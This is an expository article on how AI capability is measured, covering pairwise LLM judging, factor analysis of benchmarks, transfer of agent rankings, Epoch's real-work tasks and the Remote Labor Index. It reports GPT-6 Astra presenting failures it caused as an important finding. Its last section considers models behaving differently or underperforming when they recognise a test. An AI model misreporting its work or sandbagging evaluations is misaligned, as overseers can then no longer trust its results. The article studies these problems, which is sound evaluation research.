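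The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. For each period, they called a question easy if the three best models from the previous period had all answered it correctly. They applied item response theory to the remaining, hard questions to measure each new model's ability. An LLM judge then saw only correct solutions to easy questions, and compared new models' solutions with those of older models whose ability was already known. The researchers used these comparisons to predict the new models' ability on the hard questions.

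All the answers were correct, so correctness could not help the judge compare them. Its comparisons still predicted ability much better than the baseline, which gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. The table gives the mean squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.

| Field | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
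| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Because these errors are squared, the overall improvement is smaller than it looks. The typical error roughly halved, from about 1.17 units of ability to 0.51. The baseline is also weak because it assumes no progress. If new models were on average one unit better than older ones, that difference alone would add 1.0 to the baseline's squared error. A forecast that assumed the usual progress from one half-year to the next would have been harder to beat.

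Other methods did worse with the same solutions. Marking each solution separately gave an error of 1.01, and predicting from simple features such as length gave 0.86. Neither was reliably better than the baseline. The judge therefore probably responded to something other than length. As in the HypoArena experiment, comparing answers gave different information from marking them one at a time.

Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Companies often don't release the reasoning of their leading models, which limits the method where it would be most useful. In a coding test with the reasoning hidden, the method still did better than the baseline for all six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

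### A new kind of model

The method performed worst on the reasoning models that developers began to release in early 2025, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The researchers had calibrated the judge's comparisons on models from late 2024, none of which worked this way. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for three new models without extended reasoning and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The predictions for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low.

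In the Rasch model, an error of that size would turn a 50% chance of solving a problem into a predicted chance of 5–11%. Removing the unfamiliar reasoning text from the solutions lowered the error to 3.37, still far higher than for the other models, so the text explained at most part of the error. With five models, the drop could have been due to chance.

The new models' strength alone doesn't explain the failure either, because the error in the main tests did not grow as they moved further ahead of the best older model. The cause seems to have been a change in how a solution's appearance related to the ability of the model that wrote it. A correct solution from a reasoning model didn't look impressive enough to show how much harder a problem the model could solve.

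Pairwise judging failed in other periods too. It was no better than the baseline in four of the ten tests of past periods in science and mathematics, including mathematics in early 2026. Its clear successes were in coding and cybersecurity, where the researchers could test only two recent periods.

Comparing two answers to a prompt can provide information about how well models would do on harder tasks, which is encouraging for leaderboards. But a rule for estimating capability from such comparisons depends on the models used to derive it, and may fail when developers change how models work. Anyone who relies on such a rule should keep a set of hard questions with known answers and occasionally test new models on it.

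### One capability or several?

If performance on every kind of task depended on one underlying capability, a single rating could stand for all of them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether it does, using scores that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The data covered 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they were meant to resemble paid professional work or tasks that require several steps with tools. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

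Zhu used two kinds of test. A structural test looks for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. For example, the four economic benchmarks would form their own factor if models that did well on one also did well on the other three, whatever their scores elsewhere. A predictive test hides one benchmark's scores and predicts them from the other benchmarks, first with a single average and then with several factors. If the factors predict better, the average omits useful information.

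The structural test found only one factor. It accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, as much as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks combined. The next largest accounted for as much as 0.9 of a benchmark, below Zhu's cutoff of 1.57, which random data rarely reach. The economic benchmarks did not separate from the rest even after Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date.

The result was different in the predictive test, where a single average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in economic scores and three factors explained 81%. The difference in squared error was 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so the gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Several factors predicted better with linear methods, which fitted best, but the single average predicted better with methods based on decision trees.

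The two results are compatible because the predictive test can detect a small amount of extra information, while the structural test detects a second factor only if it is large, and with 96 configurations that threshold is high. Several factors also helped to predict the other eight benchmarks, so the single average missed something about models in general rather than about economic tasks.

Zhu recommends that developers of new benchmarks run both tests. If a benchmark passes both, it measures something distinct; if it passes only the predictive test, it shares some finer structure with the others; and if it passes neither, it mostly repeats the general trend of progress. But predicting a benchmark better from other benchmarks doesn't show that it adds information, because it would add none if the other eleven predicted it perfectly. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed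 in the data. The paper acknowledges that finding out whether economic benchmarks add something new would require hiding all four at once or comparing them with results from outside the leaderboard.

Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so benchmarks agree more when a leaderboard covers several years of models. Adjusting for date lowered the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the interval for this drop included zero. The trend doesn't separate models released in the same month, so a buyer choosing between them should expect the benchmarks to agree less.

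When Zhu predicted a score on an economic benchmark from the single average, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If two models have the same average and their errors are independent, their scores on that benchmark will typically differ by about 0.67 standard deviations. A single rating can therefore explain most of the differences among 96 configurations and still give little indication of which of two equally rated models is better at a particular kind of work.

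### Ranking agents by how well their rank transfers

Leaderboard operators can test directly whether a ranking stays the same when the tasks change. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that operators should do this routinely, and should rank agents by how well their performance holds up on new tasks, not only by their average score on the published ones.

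Their main evidence is a competition with 149 teams, whose agents handled problems in maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers ranked entries on public tasks and again on hidden ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for planning (20 teams) and −0.13 for carrying out the plans (13 teams), so for that second part the public ranking appeared not to predict the hidden one.

With only 13 teams, though, the 95% interval for the second figure runs from −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat it as no more than suggestive. The planning result is firmer and moderately favourable to the public ranking. The 20 teams had only eight different scores between them on the public tasks, and that correlation might have been higher if the tasks had separated the teams better. Average scores also fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. A fall that affects all teams equally would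 leave the ranking unchanged, but it matters to a company that needs to know how often an agent will succeed.

Patel and colleagues propose three tests, each with a larger change of tasks:

- Split the existing tasks at random, rank the agents on one part and check the ranking on the other.
- Rank the agents on all types of equipment except one, such as pumps, then test them on that one.
- Reword the tasks, rename the machines or add irrelevant details without changing what the agent has to do.

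They also say what would count against them. For example, they would expect correlations below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests, and at least one of the top three agents to drop out of the top five in 10% or more of the random splits. They have not yet run these tests.

A correlation below 0.85 doesn't by itself show that a ranking fails to transfer. If the agents are closely matched and each part contains few tasks, luck alone will change the ranking, even when the tasks are of the same kind. The random split measures how much change to expect from luck. If it gives a correlation of 0.75 and the switch to pumps gives 0.70, with equal numbers of tasks, changing the equipment made little difference. If pumps give 0.20, skill on other equipment is a poor guide to skill on pumps.

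Turning the idea into a rating is harder, because a correlation describes a whole ranking and not a single agent. Patel and colleagues suggest taking an agent's average score and subtracting penalties for changes in its rank between tests and for uneven scores across tasks, but they don't specify the size of the penalties. The second penalty could place an agent below one that it outperforms on every task. Suppose agent A scores 90 on half the tasks and 70 on the other half, while agent B scores 65 on all of them. A averages 80 with a spread of 20. If the formula subtracts the full spread, A gets 60 and B gets 65. A safer choice would be to publish the average on new types of task beside the ordinary score.

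### Performance in actual work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *Epoch Brief*, October 2026). People marked the results against the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

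Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% did not mean that 65% of the work was usable. If Epoch had scored each piece only as acceptable or not, both leading models would have scored zero. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budgets so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

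Epoch had also dropped a simple task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Dropping such tasks is reasonable if the aim is to track what models still can't do, but it lowers the average score, so the score is not an estimate of how much of Epoch's work a model could do.

In October, the work tasks and the Epoch Capabilities Index gave similar results for the two leading models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 at 164, and they tied on the work tasks. A two-point difference means little, since Fable 5.1's own score had moved by two points, to 166, by 23 October, with GPT-6 Astra still ahead.

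The next month the two measures gave different results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two newest from the same companies. These two roughly tied on the index, but on the work tasks Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. None of the six met the standard for employees. The index gave no reason to prefer either of the two leading models, although Claude Fable 5.2 was clearly more useful for Epoch's purposes.

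How surprising the 17-point gap is depends partly on the number of tasks. If the November round had 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Luck alone would then be unlikely to explain it, but the true difference could be much smaller. One organisation's tasks also cover a narrow range of work, so an advertising agency or a hospital might find a different gap or none.

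A single index can also conceal known differences between models. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time. For a customer who wanted help with programming, the software engineering score would have been a better guide than the overall one.

### Other tests of work

Not all evaluations of professional tasks agree with Epoch's. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the AI and chip industries, has a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, although it describes Astra as bad at software engineering. On Epoch's tasks, Fable 5.2 ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra.

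Both rankings could be right. SemiAnalysis chose fields in which it expects the most advanced models to matter most, and Epoch chose tasks that its own staff do. Tests of real work have protocols too, and their results depend on the choice of tasks and the standard for good work. An evaluator who says that a rating predicts performance "in the real world" has to specify which work they mean and whose standard they are using.

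The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the model's work with a paid professional's, and the model succeeds only if its work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the index began, the best agent succeeded on 2.5%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the percentages are probably out of date.

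The figures also illustrate why ratings built from comparisons between models don't measure absolute quality. Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8, which would be a large lead on any leaderboard, but it still failed on more than four projects in five.

### When a model recognises the test

All this evidence comes from evaluations, and leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This matters little for some conclusions. A model that proves a difficult theorem during a test can prove difficult theorems, whether or not it recognised the test.

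Whether a model can recognise a test matters more when its rating is supposed to predict what it will usually do. An agent might check its work, admit a failure or stay within its permissions because it has recognised an evaluation, and be less careful in an ordinary office task. A model could also hold back during a test, which would make its rating too low. New questions, more judges and tighter confidence intervals don't remove this problem if the model still recognises the test. Evaluators can reduce it by making tests more like ordinary use and comparing the results with records of the model's behaviour in everyday work.
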